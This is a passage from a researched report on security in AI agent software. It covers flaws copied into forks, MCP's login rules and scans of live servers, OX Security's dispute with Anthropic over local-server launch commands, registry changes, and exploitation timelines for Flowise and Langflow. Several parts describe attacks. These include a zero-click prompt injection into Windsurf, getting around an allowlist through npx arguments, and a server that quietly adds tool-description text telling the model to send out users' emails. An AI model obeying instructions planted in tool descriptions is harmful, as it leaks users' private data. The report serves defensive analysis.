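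The 35-point gap doesn't measure the effect on everyday programming, because the researchers chose places with a known flaw and similar code nearby, and sometimes edited the nearby code to make it insecure. They also studied copying only within a single repository, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents carry flaws from one project to another.

An earlier experiment in *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, found almost no effect. Six models were shown either the vulnerable or the patched versions of 200 functions. Seeing vulnerable code increased flaws by only 1.0 to 5.5 per cent, which could have been chance. This is compatible with Sun's results. There, the effect was also small in the backend tasks, where agents could ignore the surrounding code, and much larger in the C/C++ tasks, where they had to work with it.

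### Forks without fixes

No published study seems to measure how often fixes reach forks of OpenClaw or other agents. The closest evidence is about projects that resemble OpenClaw. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 688 AI infrastructure projects, including 53 agent projects created in February 2026, just after OpenClaw became popular. They judged 36 of the 53 to be similar to OpenClaw, though similarity doesn't prove shared code.

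Only six of those 36 were last updated in March, so most of the others had probably stopped updating within weeks. OpenClaw's third wave of advisories began in March, so any dormant project that had copied the affected code would have missed most of the fixes.

Lefeuvre and colleagues studied forks in general, using an archive of public code from May 2024, before OpenClaw existed. They traced each known flaw from the commit that introduced it through every repository sharing that history, and looked for versions without the fix. They found 1.7 million forks whose latest version seemed to lack at least one fix.

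That number greatly overstates the danger to users. Many forks are personal copies that someone made to propose a change and then abandoned. Only 1,364 had more than 100 stars and more than ten forks of their own. Some maintainers had applied the fix in a way the search didn't recognise, or had changed the code so much that the flaw no longer mattered.

The researchers examined 195 cases by hand, each pairing a popular fork with a serious flaw, and confirmed that the fix was missing in 135 (69 per cent). The figure would have been 41 per cent without a correction for fixes that maintainers had copied across manually. The count of 1.7 million forks doesn't include that correction. One fork accounted for 100 of the 195 cases. The researchers didn't test whether an attack would work.

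### Finding and repairing the copies

Clone detection compares the text or structure of code to find pieces that resemble known vulnerable code. It needs no manifest or shared history, so it could find a file like the one SGLang adapted from vLLM. Lefeuvre and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Yi and others used clone detection on 16 forks of two blockchain projects and found unpatched flaws in 13.

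It works less well when developers have rewritten the code. Dong and colleagues give an example from two tools for training models, LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift. In LLaMA-Factory, a user could supply the location of a malicious model file, which the program then loaded unsafely. The same attack worked on ms-swift, although its code was different and passed the location through a separate command before loading the file.

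Dong and colleagues built InfraScope to find such cases. It is a set of AI agents that start from a known flaw and look for the same weakness in other projects. In a test with eight known flaws and 20 projects, it reported 31 possible flaws, of which 24 were real. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, found slightly more real flaws from the same starting points but used over seven times as many tokens. Someone still has to remove the false reports, preferably before they reach a volunteer maintainer.

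An ordinary text search for calls to pickle would be a sensible way to start looking for flaws like ShadowMQ. It finds both copied and independently written code, but a person then has to check which calls handle data from outsiders.

Finding a vulnerable copy doesn't help unless somebody repairs it. Lefeuvre and colleagues reported 127 of their 135 cases to fork maintainers, who had responded to 13, confirming nine and rejecting four. The maintainers of Sony's Linux kernel fork fixed their flaws within days, but most who replied said they lacked the people to keep up with the original project.

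Notices are therefore most useful for active forks with a working security contact. An agent project could keep a list of these forks and send them each advisory with a link to the exact fix. Zhang and colleagues found that many of OpenClaw's advisories can't be traced to a fix commit, so OpenClaw would need to improve its records first. Developers who copy a single file could record the source project, file and commit in a standard format, so that a tool could warn them when the original changes.

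Moving copied code into a shared library helps more, because a fix can then reach every user as an ordinary dependency update, although pinned versions and slow updates can still delay it. But developers often copy code because they want to change it, usually for speed, and they won't switch to a library that doesn't allow those changes.

A shared library protects only the programs that use its safe functions. The Hacker News reported that the maintainers of pyzmq, the Python library for ZeroMQ, had also addressed the ShadowMQ problem. But SGLang's image module received raw bytes and called pickle on them directly, so a safer message-reading function in pyzmq wouldn't have protected it. A shared component for model servers would have to handle both the connection and the decoding, and accept only plain data. Projects would also need an automated check to reject new code that bypasses the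 component.

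## Protocols, registries and hosts: one change for many projects

Model servers still lack a shared component of that kind, but MCP already gives agent projects several places where one change could reach thousands of them. MCP's maintainers write the specification and publish official development kits, which are libraries that handle the protocol's messages. Registries list MCP servers, and hosting services run some of them. The people in charge at each point have different powers:

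| Shared point | How a change reaches projects | What the people in charge can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Developers read the new rules and change their code | Nothing directly |
| Official development kit | Developers upgrade the package | Unsafe operations, unless a developer overrides the kit or keeps an old version |
| Registry | Publishers meet new conditions when they list a server or a version | New listings, but not copies that users have already installed |
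| Hosting service | The host changes the gateway in front of its servers | Any request to a server it hosts |

Only a host can impose a rule on already-running servers without waiting for each developer to act, and it can do this only for its customers' servers.

### From the specification to the kits

Kits can adopt a change to the specification quickly. MCP's maintainers froze the text of their latest revision on 21 May 2026 and published it on 28 July, which gave the kits' maintainers about ten weeks to test it. The protocol's maintainers rank the official kits in tiers and expect the top tier to support a revision within that window. They also require the kits' test suite to cover a proposed standard before it can become final, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that all four top-tier kits (TypeScript, Python, Go and C#) supported the revision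 on the day it came out, and that the Rust kit supported it in beta.

After that, projects take the usual time to update their dependencies. The July revision may have lengthened this delay because it both tightened login rules and removed sessions, which let a server remember a client between requests. A developer whose server relies on sessions has to rewrite part of it to adopt the revision, and may put off the security changes too.

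### Five versions of the login rules

Anyone on the internet may be able to reach a remote MCP server, so it often needs a way to check who is calling. MCP's rules for this use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. It works roughly like this:

1. The user's application, called the client, contacts the MCP server. The server refuses the request and points the client to an authorization server, which handles logins.
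2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server and opens a login page in the user's browser.
3. The user approves, and the authorization server sends the client a one-time code.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to every later request.

MCP began without any of this. In Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024), the maintainers left authentication out of the core specification and let developers invent their own. They have tightened the rules four times since:

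| Revision | Main changes |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No standard method |
| March 2025 | OAuth becomes the standard method |
| June 2025 | Servers must check that each token was issued for them |
| November 2025 | A safer way for clients to identify themselves becomes the preferred one |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server sent a code, if the reply names one |

The June 2025 change limits the damage a malicious server can do. When a client requests a token, it must name the server the token is for, and Model Context Protocol's maintainers require servers to reject tokens meant for any other server. A malicious weather server therefore can't take the token it receives and use it on the same user's payroll server.

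The July 2026 change deals with clients that use many authorization servers. An attacker who runs one of them could try to trick a client into handing over a code that came from another. The client now records which authorization server it expects and checks that the name matches before using the code. Authorization servers don't yet have to include their names, though the maintainers expect to require this later.

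Model Context Protocol's maintainers have also changed how clients identify themselves. In March 2025, they recommended dynamic client registration, in which any program can sign itself up with a server automatically, so that people could connect to servers their client's developers had never heard of. Since November 2025, they have preferred metadata documents, in which developers publish a description of their client and the addresses that may receive its login codes. The document's web address serves as the client's identifier, and the authorization server fetches the document and checks the login request against it. The July 2026 revision deprecated dynamic registration, but under the twelve-month rule it will remain in the specification until at least July 2027.

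Authentication has stayed optional throughout. The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), still label authorization "OPTIONAL", and the strict requirements apply only to projects that choose to support it. A server that lets everyone in therefore complies with the specification, although researchers sometimes describe OAuth as mandatory for remote servers. There is a reasonable case for keeping it optional, because a server that offers public weather data may not need a login, but it also means that a developer who forgets to add one hasn't broken any rule.

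A specification can still have some influence on developers if popular clients refuse to work with software that ignores it. The November 2025 MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires a client to stop if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for PKCE, a safeguard that makes a stolen login code useless to anyone but the client that requested it. This gives developers with an older login system a strong reason to upgrade, since their users can't connect. MCP has no similar rule requiring clients to refuse a server with no login at all.

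### What live servers do

Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up. The best evidence on what servers do comes from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They found 28,715 possible servers using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly to MCP's opening message. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found only one that wasn't an MCP server.

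| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A static token or key is a fixed secret that the client sends with each request. It can work well for one person's server, but it doesn't provide a standard way for many users to log in and give consent.

Anyone who finds one of the 3,233 open servers can use its tools. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of them and found that most were tests or demonstrations that didn't seem to hold sensitive data, so the 40.55 per cent figure greatly overstates how many servers are leaking something important. But one server in the selection was a company's internal customer database, which its operators had left open by mistake. It held more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

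Zhou and colleagues then looked for flaws in servers that did use OAuth. They could test only a small fraction of them:

| Selection step | Servers left |
|---|---|
| Used OAuth | 2,428 |
| Advertised dynamic client registration | 1,118 |
| Weren't duplicates (387 removed) | 731 |
| Required a login in practice (32 removed) | 699 |
| Could be tested (573 removed) | 126 |
| Asked the user to approve the login (7 removed) | 119 |

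The researchers required dynamic registration because they would otherwise have had to sign up with each server by hand. Of the 573 servers they couldn't test, 316 had strict company access controls, 207 had connection or other failures, and 50 turned out not to support dynamic registration.

All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and together they had 325. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6 per cent of the servers. If a server doesn't properly check registrations, for example, an attacker may be able to register a client that sends login codes to the attacker's website, then trick a user into approving it. Many of the flaws could expose private information or let an attacker take over an account. The researchers reported their findings and obtained nine CVEs.

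The result can't be generalised to all OAuth servers, because the 119 are only about 5 per cent of the OAuth group and all use the registration method that caused the most trouble. The selection also left out servers with strict company controls, which may be better protected. But a simple count of OAuth servers would have treated all 119 as protected, so such a count reveals little about actual protection.

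Moving to metadata documents should remove some of these flaws, but it requires the authorization server to fetch a web address supplied by a stranger. Unless developers guard against it, the stranger could point the server at a private page inside the company's network.

One snapshot can't show whether the revisions changed what developers do. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a study of the official MCP Registry, contains some evidence of old habits. An automated scanner raised a serious warning about 136 of the 308 servers (44.2 per cent) that declared an old connection method called SSE, compared with 12.3 per cent of those that declared its replacement. MCP's maintainers deprecated SSE in March 2025 and the registry's records begin that September, so developers were still publishing servers that used it at least five months later.

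### What a host can impose

Smithery is a commercial service that lists MCP servers and hosts many of them. Every request to a hosted server goes through Smithery's gateway, which requires an OAuth token before the session starts, so the server's developer doesn't have to write any login code.

*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) compared 150 MCP servers listed on Smithery with 29 from the official registry. The Smithery sample had 50 servers from the most used group, 50 from a middle group and 50 from a much less popular group. Only 76 of the 179 servers accepted a connection within five seconds. All the reachable servers from Smithery's list ran on Smithery's own platform, and none of the reachable servers from the official registry did.

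| | Hosted by Smithery | Hosted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 56 | 20 |
| Required authentication | 53 (95%) | 10 (50%) |
| Let anyone see the tools | 0 | 7 (35%) |
| Failed during connection | 3 | 3 |

Smithery's gateway readily explains the zero. A host can put the same login requirement on every server, including those whose developers know nothing about OAuth. But we can't tell from the comparison how many of these servers would have been open without the gateway. Developers who choose Smithery may be more careful or have more to protect, and some would have added a login anyway. Sohail makes the same point and doesn't attribute the whole difference to hosting.

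The 35 per cent figure is also very uncertain. With seven open servers out of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 18 to 57 per cent. Sohail treats 29 servers as the official registry's full set of remote servers, although Kraishan found thousands of records with remote addresses there in August 2026. Sohail also dates the measurements to June 2025, three months before the registry's first record, so that date is probably wrong. Zhou's 40.55 per cent is a much better estimate for remote servers in general.

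A server that requires a login can still be unsafe, because the gateway checks the caller and not the tools. The login can also keep out people who want to inspect the tools. Sohail wanted to scan tool descriptions for hidden instructions to the model, but 63 of the 76 reachable servers required a login. The scanner could check only the seven open ones, and found nothing wrong. Sohail suggests a public, signed log of tool descriptions, so that outsiders could inspect them without an account.

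A shared gateway also concentrates risk. If its login code had one of the flaws Zhou and colleagues found, every server behind it could be vulnerable. But the host could protect them all with one fix, whereas the developers of the 119 tested servers have to fix their own.

### The dispute over local servers

MCP's OAuth rules don't cover local servers, which run on the same machine as the client. The client starts a local server by running a command from its settings, then exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio). The company OX Security argued in 2026 that this setup was dangerous because the official kits run whatever command they receive.

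This is harmless when users write their own settings. The trouble starts when an outsider can change them:

1. A developer builds a web application with a form for adding MCP servers.
2. An attacker enters a harmful command where the application expects one that starts a server.
3. The application passes the command to the kit, which runs it on the application's machine.

In *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, OX Security reports running commands on six live platforms. Its researchers got into Windsurf, a code editor, through a prompt injection that didn't require the user to click anything.

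OX asked Anthropic, which created MCP, to change the official kits so that they ran only commands on an approved list or in a manifest, a file that declares the permitted commands in advance. According to OX, Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour expected and the launch method a secure default, and said developers were responsible for checking input.

OX's best argument is that developers keep making the same mistake. It listed ten affected products, and leaving each team to find and fix the problem has had uneven results:

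| Status in OX's list | Products |
|---|---|
| Patched | LiteLLM, Bisheng, DocsGPT |
| Reported, with no patch listed | GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz, Windsurf |
| Warning | Upsonic |

The list is undated, so developers may have fixed more of these since. It still resembles the history of OpenClaw's messaging adapters, where maintainers had to fix the same identity mistake 13 times. A guard in the kit would also protect projects that OX never examined, including those whose developers don't realise that a settings field can run any program.

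The best argument for Anthropic's position is that the launch method is meant to run programs. Someone who can set up a local server on their own computer can already run programs there, so the kit gives them no new power. The security failure happens when an application lets strangers run programs on that computer, and the kit can't distinguish the owner's commands from an attacker's.

An approved list may not help much either. Many local servers start through general-purpose launchers such as npx, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages, so a list that permits npx also permits the many packages npx can run. OX's researchers got around Upsonic's existing list of allowed commands by changing the arguments they passed to npm and npx.

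OX's headline numbers also make the danger look larger than the evidence supports. The 150 million downloads include repeated installations, and an application is exposed to this attack only if an outsider can influence the launch command. OX is also wrong that changing the kits would protect everyone instantly, because each project would still have to upgrade.

Anthropic is right that launching a program isn't a flaw in itself, but the kits could make the dangerous use harder to choose by accident. By default, they could run only commands listed in full, arguments included, in a manifest that ships with the application. Developers who wanted to accept other commands would have to turn on a clearly named option. LangChain made a similar change when it stopped looking up secrets unless a developer asked for it. The new default would break some applications, and developers could turn it off,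 as with other safer defaults, but protecting everyone else seems worth those drawbacks.

The Model Context Protocol specification so far leaves it to developers to limit launch commands. Its list of changes for July 2026 includes no new limit, although the kits' maintainers could add one without changing the specification. OX advises developers to keep outside input away from the launch settings, or to use it only to choose from trusted commands prepared in advance. It also recommends running the application in a sandbox.

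### Registries and servers that change after approval

Registry operators could refuse unsafe servers, but many don't check them closely. OX submitted a harmless test version of a malicious server to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it. A publisher turned away by one registry can also try another. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) covers 17,630 entries from six marketplaces. It found that 41.9 per cent of projects appeared in more than one marketplace but only 6.9 per cent appeared in four or more, so no single marketplace could set rules for all of them.

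More than half of the entries were placeholders, abandoned projects or otherwise of little use. Among the 8,060 valid servers, 40.9 per cent had been updated in the previous 90 days. Guo and colleagues also report that 21.9 per cent had been inactive for over a year. MCP was less than a year old when the paper came out in September 2025, so some of those repositories probably began as something else. Many listed servers have nobody working on them regularly, and a new registry rule wouldn't give their users a fix.

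Servers with active developers bring a different problem, because the server a user approved may not be the one they are using a month later. Kraishan downloaded the whole official registry in August 2026, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, the study compared each version with the next:

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
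|---|---|
| Any change to the description, packages or remote address | 51.1% |
| A silent change | 40.6% |
| A new description | 36.4% |
| A remote address on a different host | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change silent if the server's description or destination changed but its identifiers stayed the same. Most of these servers had changed only their description, and even a corrected typo would count. The 370 servers that moved to a different host are more worrying, because a client that looks up the same name again could start sending its requests to a different machine without the user knowing. Most of the moves were probably routine, but the registry's records don't show whether a developer changed hosting companies or an attacker took over the listing.

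The registry doesn't record the most important changes, which are changes to a server's tool descriptions. None of the 72,606 records includes these descriptions, which the client fetches from the server itself. Suppose a user approves a calendar server with a tool that reads appointments. The server's operator later adds a sentence to the tool's description telling the model to include the user's recent emails in every request. The server's name and registry entry can stay the same, and the new instruction will reach the model the next time the client fetches the descriptions.

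How long an approval remains valid depends partly on where the server runs. Pinning a local server's version keeps its own code from changing, but the operator of a remote server can replace the program at any time. Servers can notify clients when their tools change, but a malicious operator can skip the notice, and sending one doesn't mean the user has approved the change.

Kraishan found that half of the servers that changed had done so within a day of their first version. This measures how quickly listings change after publication, not how soon a particular user's approval becomes outdated, so the paper goes too far in concluding that a typical review at installation is out of date almost immediately. Developers often correct mistakes soon after publishing, and someone who installs the server months later would review the corrected version.

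It isn't clear how often changes make a server dangerous. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious warning from Kraishan's scanner, but hurried development could explain both the changes and the warnings. The scanner raised serious warnings for 11.1 per cent of the 14,353 servers whose code it checked. Kraishan hand-checked a sample for false alarms and estimates that about 7.6 per cent of the servers had a real problem. Most of these problems involved servers left open to the network. The scanner found no tool descriptions with obvious hidden instructions, though it could have missed disguised ones.

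Clients could deal with much of this themselves. When a user approves a server, the client can save the server's host name and a fingerprint of its tool descriptions, then ask again if either changes. Kraishan recommends saving the host name and a fingerprint of any installed package. Kraishan also wants the registry to record tool descriptions and treat a new host as a change that needs fresh consent.

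Changes of host are rare enough to justify a warning. They occurred 441 times in 37,160 updates, about once in every 84. Changes to a server's general description were 11 times as common and usually matter less. Nobody has measured how often tool descriptions change, so it's hard to predict how many warnings those changes would cause.

An operator can change what a tool does without changing its description, and a fingerprint would not detect this. A list of permitted tools wouldn't either, since the tool's name stays the same. Fewer than four in ten MCP applications ask the user to approve each call, and doing so would reveal a suspicious request but not what the server does with an ordinary one. The safest approach with a remote server is to give it access only to data the user is willing to let its operator see.

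## From a released fix to an updated running agent

Only the operator can update a self-hosted agent, whereas a hosting company can update the servers it runs. After the maintainers publish a fixed version to a registry, the operator has to download it and then restart the agent, because a running program keeps the old code in memory. An assistant like OpenClaw is meant to run all the time, so its operator may have no other reason to restart it.

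### Ways to receive an update

Flowise is an open-source tool for building agents and other language-model applications by dragging components around a screen. Under its update instructions, someone who installed it with npm runs one command to update it and another to start it again. Someone who runs it in a container has to download the new image, stop and delete the old container, and start a new one, because restarting the old container would still use the old image. The suggested command attaches no outside storage to the new container, so an operator who kept data inside the old one could lose it. Such an operator has a good reason to put off the update until there is time for a backup.

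Customers of a hosted service don't have to install fixes themselves. A flaw in Flowise let strangers reset other people's passwords on both the company's cloud service and self-hosted copies, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-58434* (2025). The company could fix the cloud service for every customer at once, but each self-hosting operator had to install version 3.0.6.

Hosting also can't undo attacks that happened before a patch. SC Media's *CISA adds Metabase, Windows and Cisco Secure Firewall flaws to exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a flaw in Metabase, a data analysis tool that isn't agent software. Metabase's cloud customers got the patch automatically, while people running their own copies had to update them themselves. But the flaw was a zero-day, meaning attackers knew about it before a patch existed, so cloud customers still had reason to ask whether someone had already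 taken their data.

Automatic updates can give self-hosted software some of the same benefit. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites research on 8.4 million vulnerable machines, which found that silent updates took 27 days to patch half of them, compared with 41 days for manual updates. The research dates from 2015 or earlier and didn't cover agents. The two-week gain is useful but not huge, perhaps because a silent update can't reach a computer that is switched off or a program that nobody restarts.

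Automatic updates can also install a malicious release, or a change like the new session format in OpenClaw 2.0. They work best for small security releases that an operator can easily reverse.

| Method | What has to happen | Who is likely to learn of an advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The host updates its servers | The host, and customers if the host tells them |
| Automatic update | The program installs the new version and restarts | Possibly nobody, but the fix arrives anyway |
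| Container image | The operator downloads the image and replaces the container | Operators who scan their images or follow the project |
| Manual installation | The operator runs the update and restarts the program | Operators who follow the project or a security bulletin |

The last two groups can easily miss an advisory. GitHub's alerts cover packages that a repository declares, and someone who installed Flowise as a finished program may have no repository. In September 2025, CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN610* (2025) passed on several Flowise advisories within a day. CERT-Renater serves France's research and education network, so a university administrator there might have seen the notice, but a hobbyist probably wouldn't have.

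Reading the release notes wouldn't have helped much. Flowise's notes for version 3.0.6 don't mention an advisory or a critical flaw. The fix for the most serious flaw is probably the one listed as "Bugfix/JSON5 Parsing", alongside a cosmetic fix to a background colour.

### Flowise: attacks seven months after the fix

That flaw, CVE-2025-59528, was in how Flowise read the settings users enter to connect an agent to an outside MCP server. Flowise ran the settings as JavaScript, so an attacker could submit code instead and take over the machine running Flowise.

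GCVE's *GHSA-3GCM-F6QX-FF7P* (2025), a copy of the project's advisory, gives 15 September 2025 as the publication date and 3.0.6 as the fixed version. Flowise (2025) dates the next release, 3.0.7, to the same day, so the fix was out by then. The CVE followed on 22 September, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025), the US government's record of the flaw.

ThreatCluster's *Critical Flowise RCE Vulnerability Exploited, Thousands of Systems at Risk* dates the first known attack to 6 April 2026, 203 days after the advisory. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* quotes Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck, whose decoy systems detected it. All the activity came from a single internet address. Decoys can miss attacks aimed at particular victims, so someone may have used the flaw earlier.

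Some operators may never have received a warning because the advisory may have left out affected versions. It lists only 3.0.5, while SecurityWeek and CERT-Renater include earlier versions. If they are right, a scanner that relied on the advisory would have missed the flaw on a computer running 3.0.4.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. CISA doesn't seem to have added the Flowise flaw. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-59528* (2026) records it as exploited on 10 April but not yet in CISA's catalogue. In November 2026, 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker*, which copies the catalogue, still did not list Flowise among its vendors. An operator who patched only what CISA listed would have left this flaw open.

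### Langflow: attacks within a day

Langflow is a similar visual tool for building AI applications. Its users can share a "flow" publicly so that visitors can run it without logging in. The flaw, CVE-2026-33017, let a visitor send a replacement flow containing Python code, which Langflow would run.

OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026) dates the advisory to the evening of 17 March 2026, and OSV's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the CVE to 20 March. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-33017*, links to a report by the security company Sysdig with "in 20 hours" in its title. If the 20 hours are counted from the advisory, the first attacks came on the afternoon of 18 March. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) shows that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 25 March and gave agencies until 8 April.

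The official record gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version but doesn't date that release, so it isn't clear whether operators had a complete fix when the attacks began. Many thought they had one in version 1.8.2, but JFrog's *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* reports that this version was still exploitable despite being widely described as patched. Langflow's maintainers quickly corrected the list of affected versions in GitHub's database once JFrog told them. Until then, an operator could have updated promptly, checked the version number and still been exposed.

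Langflow operators also had to keep updating as attackers moved on to other flaws:

- CISA had listed CVE-2025-3248 in May 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw Added to CISA KEV List Amid Ongoing Exploitation Evidence*. The maintainers fixed it by requiring a login, which they couldn't do for a feature meant to serve the public.
- CISA listed CVE-2025-34291 in May 2026, according to Rankiteo's *Langflow*.
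- CISA had listed CVE-2026-9198 by 6 August. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the affected versions as 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, which include the March fix.
- Attackers had begun using CVE-2026-0768 by 1 September, as reported by Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*.

With a record like this, taking a Langflow server off the public internet is probably worth more than any single update.

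A third case falls between the other two. The workflow tool n8n, which can also run AI agents, had a flaw that let a logged-in attacker run code. SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities* dates the patch to December 2025 and the flaw's entry in the catalogue to a Wednesday. That was 11 March 2026, judging by Paganini's (2026) report, *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in n8n to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, published the next day.

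| | Flowise | Langflow | n8n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | By 15 September 2025 | Version 1.9.0, date unclear | December 2025 |
| Advisory or disclosure | 15 September 2025 | 17 March 2026 | December 2025 |
| CVE record | 22 September 2025 | 20 March 2026 | Date unclear |
| First observed attack | 6 April 2026 | About 18 March 2026 | By 11 March 2026 |
| CISA's catalogue | No entry found | 25 March 2026 | 11 March 2026 |

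### Why the overall pace looks unchanged

Lbath and colleagues, at the US standards agency NIST and universities in Grenoble and Maryland, searched a decade of public records on software in general for signs that attackers are getting faster, as an attack within 20 hours might suggest. They found that the number of published flaws had more than doubled in 2026, but that two important delays had not changed noticeably.

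The first interval is the time from report to fix. The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' reports to software vendors and gives the vendors 120 days to respond. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter's median was higher, at 148 days, but it covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases. The 120-day deadline probably explains much of the median's steadiness, so the median isn't a good guide to agent projects. LangChain's maintainers, for example, published their December fix in under three weeks.

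The second is the time from disclosure to attack. For this, Lbath and colleagues used CISA's catalogue, taking flaws that CISA had listed within 90 days of their CVE record. The median gap between the two dates was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 (the 2026 figure covers records published up to mid-July). CISA listed between 24 and 30 per cent of each year's entries on or before the day of the record.

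The 90-day limit makes the years comparable. Without it, attacks would seem to come faster in recent years, because the slowest cases from those years wouldn't have happened yet. But the limit also excludes cases like Flowise, where the first known attack came 196 days after the CVE record, although Flowise would be missing anyway because CISA doesn't seem to have listed it. The median therefore covers only flaws that attackers use early and doesn't measure how long the others remain useful to them.

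CISA listed Langflow five days after its CVE record, at the upper end of the usual range, but the attacks seem to have started two days before the record. The measure depends on when CISA adds an entry, so attackers could start after one day instead of three without changing the median much. I think the steady median is good evidence against a dramatic change in the catalogue, but weaker evidence about the first few hours after an advisory.

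Other data suggest that attacks are coming faster. Lbath and colleagues cite estimates by the security company Mandiant that the average time from a patch to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023. For 2025, Mandiant estimates that the first attack came an average of 7 days before the patch. Most of that fall happened before language models were finding flaws in real software, and before or early in the period that the catalogue figures cover. Public attack code, however, appeared slightly later in 2026, at a median of 5 days after the record, compared with 1 or 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

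Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for why the delays have stayed steady. Defenders may be handling more flaws at the same pace, or attackers may not yet be using AI widely or in ways that the catalogues capture. The records can't show which explanation is right. In demonstrations, models have built working attacks from public fixes within hours.

Neither delay includes the time an operator takes to install a fix, which was the main problem for Flowise. The researchers suggest that this may now be the most important delay, citing Verizon's finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26 per cent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. They advise operators to apply updates by default and measure how long each one takes to reach their systems. Few people running an agent at home will measure this, so the default matters most for them.

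### Counting exposed agents

When attackers start using a flaw in a program, security companies often publish a count of exposed installations. A scanner tries to connect to a huge number of internet addresses and compares each reply with known features of the program, such as the title of its login page. It then counts the addresses that seem to run the program and accept connections from strangers.

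Condon estimated that 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise installations were on the public internet in April. ThreatCluster's summary called all of them "vulnerable", but installations running 3.0.6 or later don't have the flaw. The project's advisory also says that an attacker needs an API token, a password for programs, but GitLab's entry for a related flaw says that Flowise required no login unless the operator set a username and password. The number of installations at risk therefore depended on their versions and settings, which a count of addresses doesn't show.

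Counts of OpenClaw installations need the same care. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email, ...* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) quotes a Reddit post that mentions "900+ exposed Clawdbot gateways", using an earlier name for OpenClaw. The quoted line is of little use as an estimate because it gives no scan date or method. OpenClaw's gateway is normally closed to other machines, so a scan would mostly find copies that someone had opened, deliberately or by using a container's defaults. An open gateway might still require a password, but if it doesn't, the newest version can be as dangerous as an old one.

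Published totals can differ for several reasons:

- **Confirmation.** Zhou and colleagues found 28,715 possible MCP servers through search engines, but only 7,973 replied correctly to MCP's opening message. Either number could appear in a headline.
- **Names and ports.** A search for "OpenClaw" may miss copies that still identify themselves as Clawdbot, or that run on an unusual port.
- **Timing.** A total collected over a month includes machines that were online only briefly, and can count one machine twice if its address changes.
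- **Decoys.** Security companies run fake or deliberately exposed systems to attract attackers, and other companies' scanners may count them.

A scan can also miss agents that are at risk. An OpenClaw assistant whose gateway is not exposed to the internet still reads web pages and emails, so a prompt injection can reach it.

### What OpenClaw's users reported

Akhond and colleagues studied security problems from the users' perspective. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and had two language models flag those that might concern security. The researchers checked the 1,218 posts that both models flagged and kept 162. They also kept 180 of the 358 issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub repository.

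The researchers found 521 examples of security weaknesses in the posts and issues. Problems with access were the most common (35.3 per cent), followed by exposure of sensitive information (18.4 per cent) and injection (16.7 per cent). These reports are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and the percentages don't show how common each problem is among OpenClaw's users. The count of posts may also be too low. The researchers checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found no mistakes, but the models could still have missed a few hundred among the more than 20,000 rejected posts.

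The Reddit posts mostly described problems with how people had set up or used OpenClaw. One post mentioned an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, passwords stored as plain text and a lack of logs. Another user's agent got stuck repeating a task overnight and used about two million tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The GitHub issues more often described faults in the code, such as a failure to check input. The study doesn't divide the 521 examples into deployment problems and code flaws, and some were both. For example, in one GitHub issue, the way a container exposed the gateway interacted badly with OpenClaw's connection checks.

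The researchers also extracted 543 suggestions from the comments on the Reddit posts:

| Type of suggestion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's access | 27% | Give it a GitHub token that can only propose changes |
| Isolate it | 17% | Run it in a container with read-only permissions |
| Monitor it | 14% | Record its actions for later review |
| Check add-ons | 12% | Write your own skills instead of installing other people's |
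| Protect credentials | 10% | Use separate credentials for each service |
| Require human approval | 10% | Have it ask before making changes |
| Restrict the network | 10% | Keep the gateway off the public internet |

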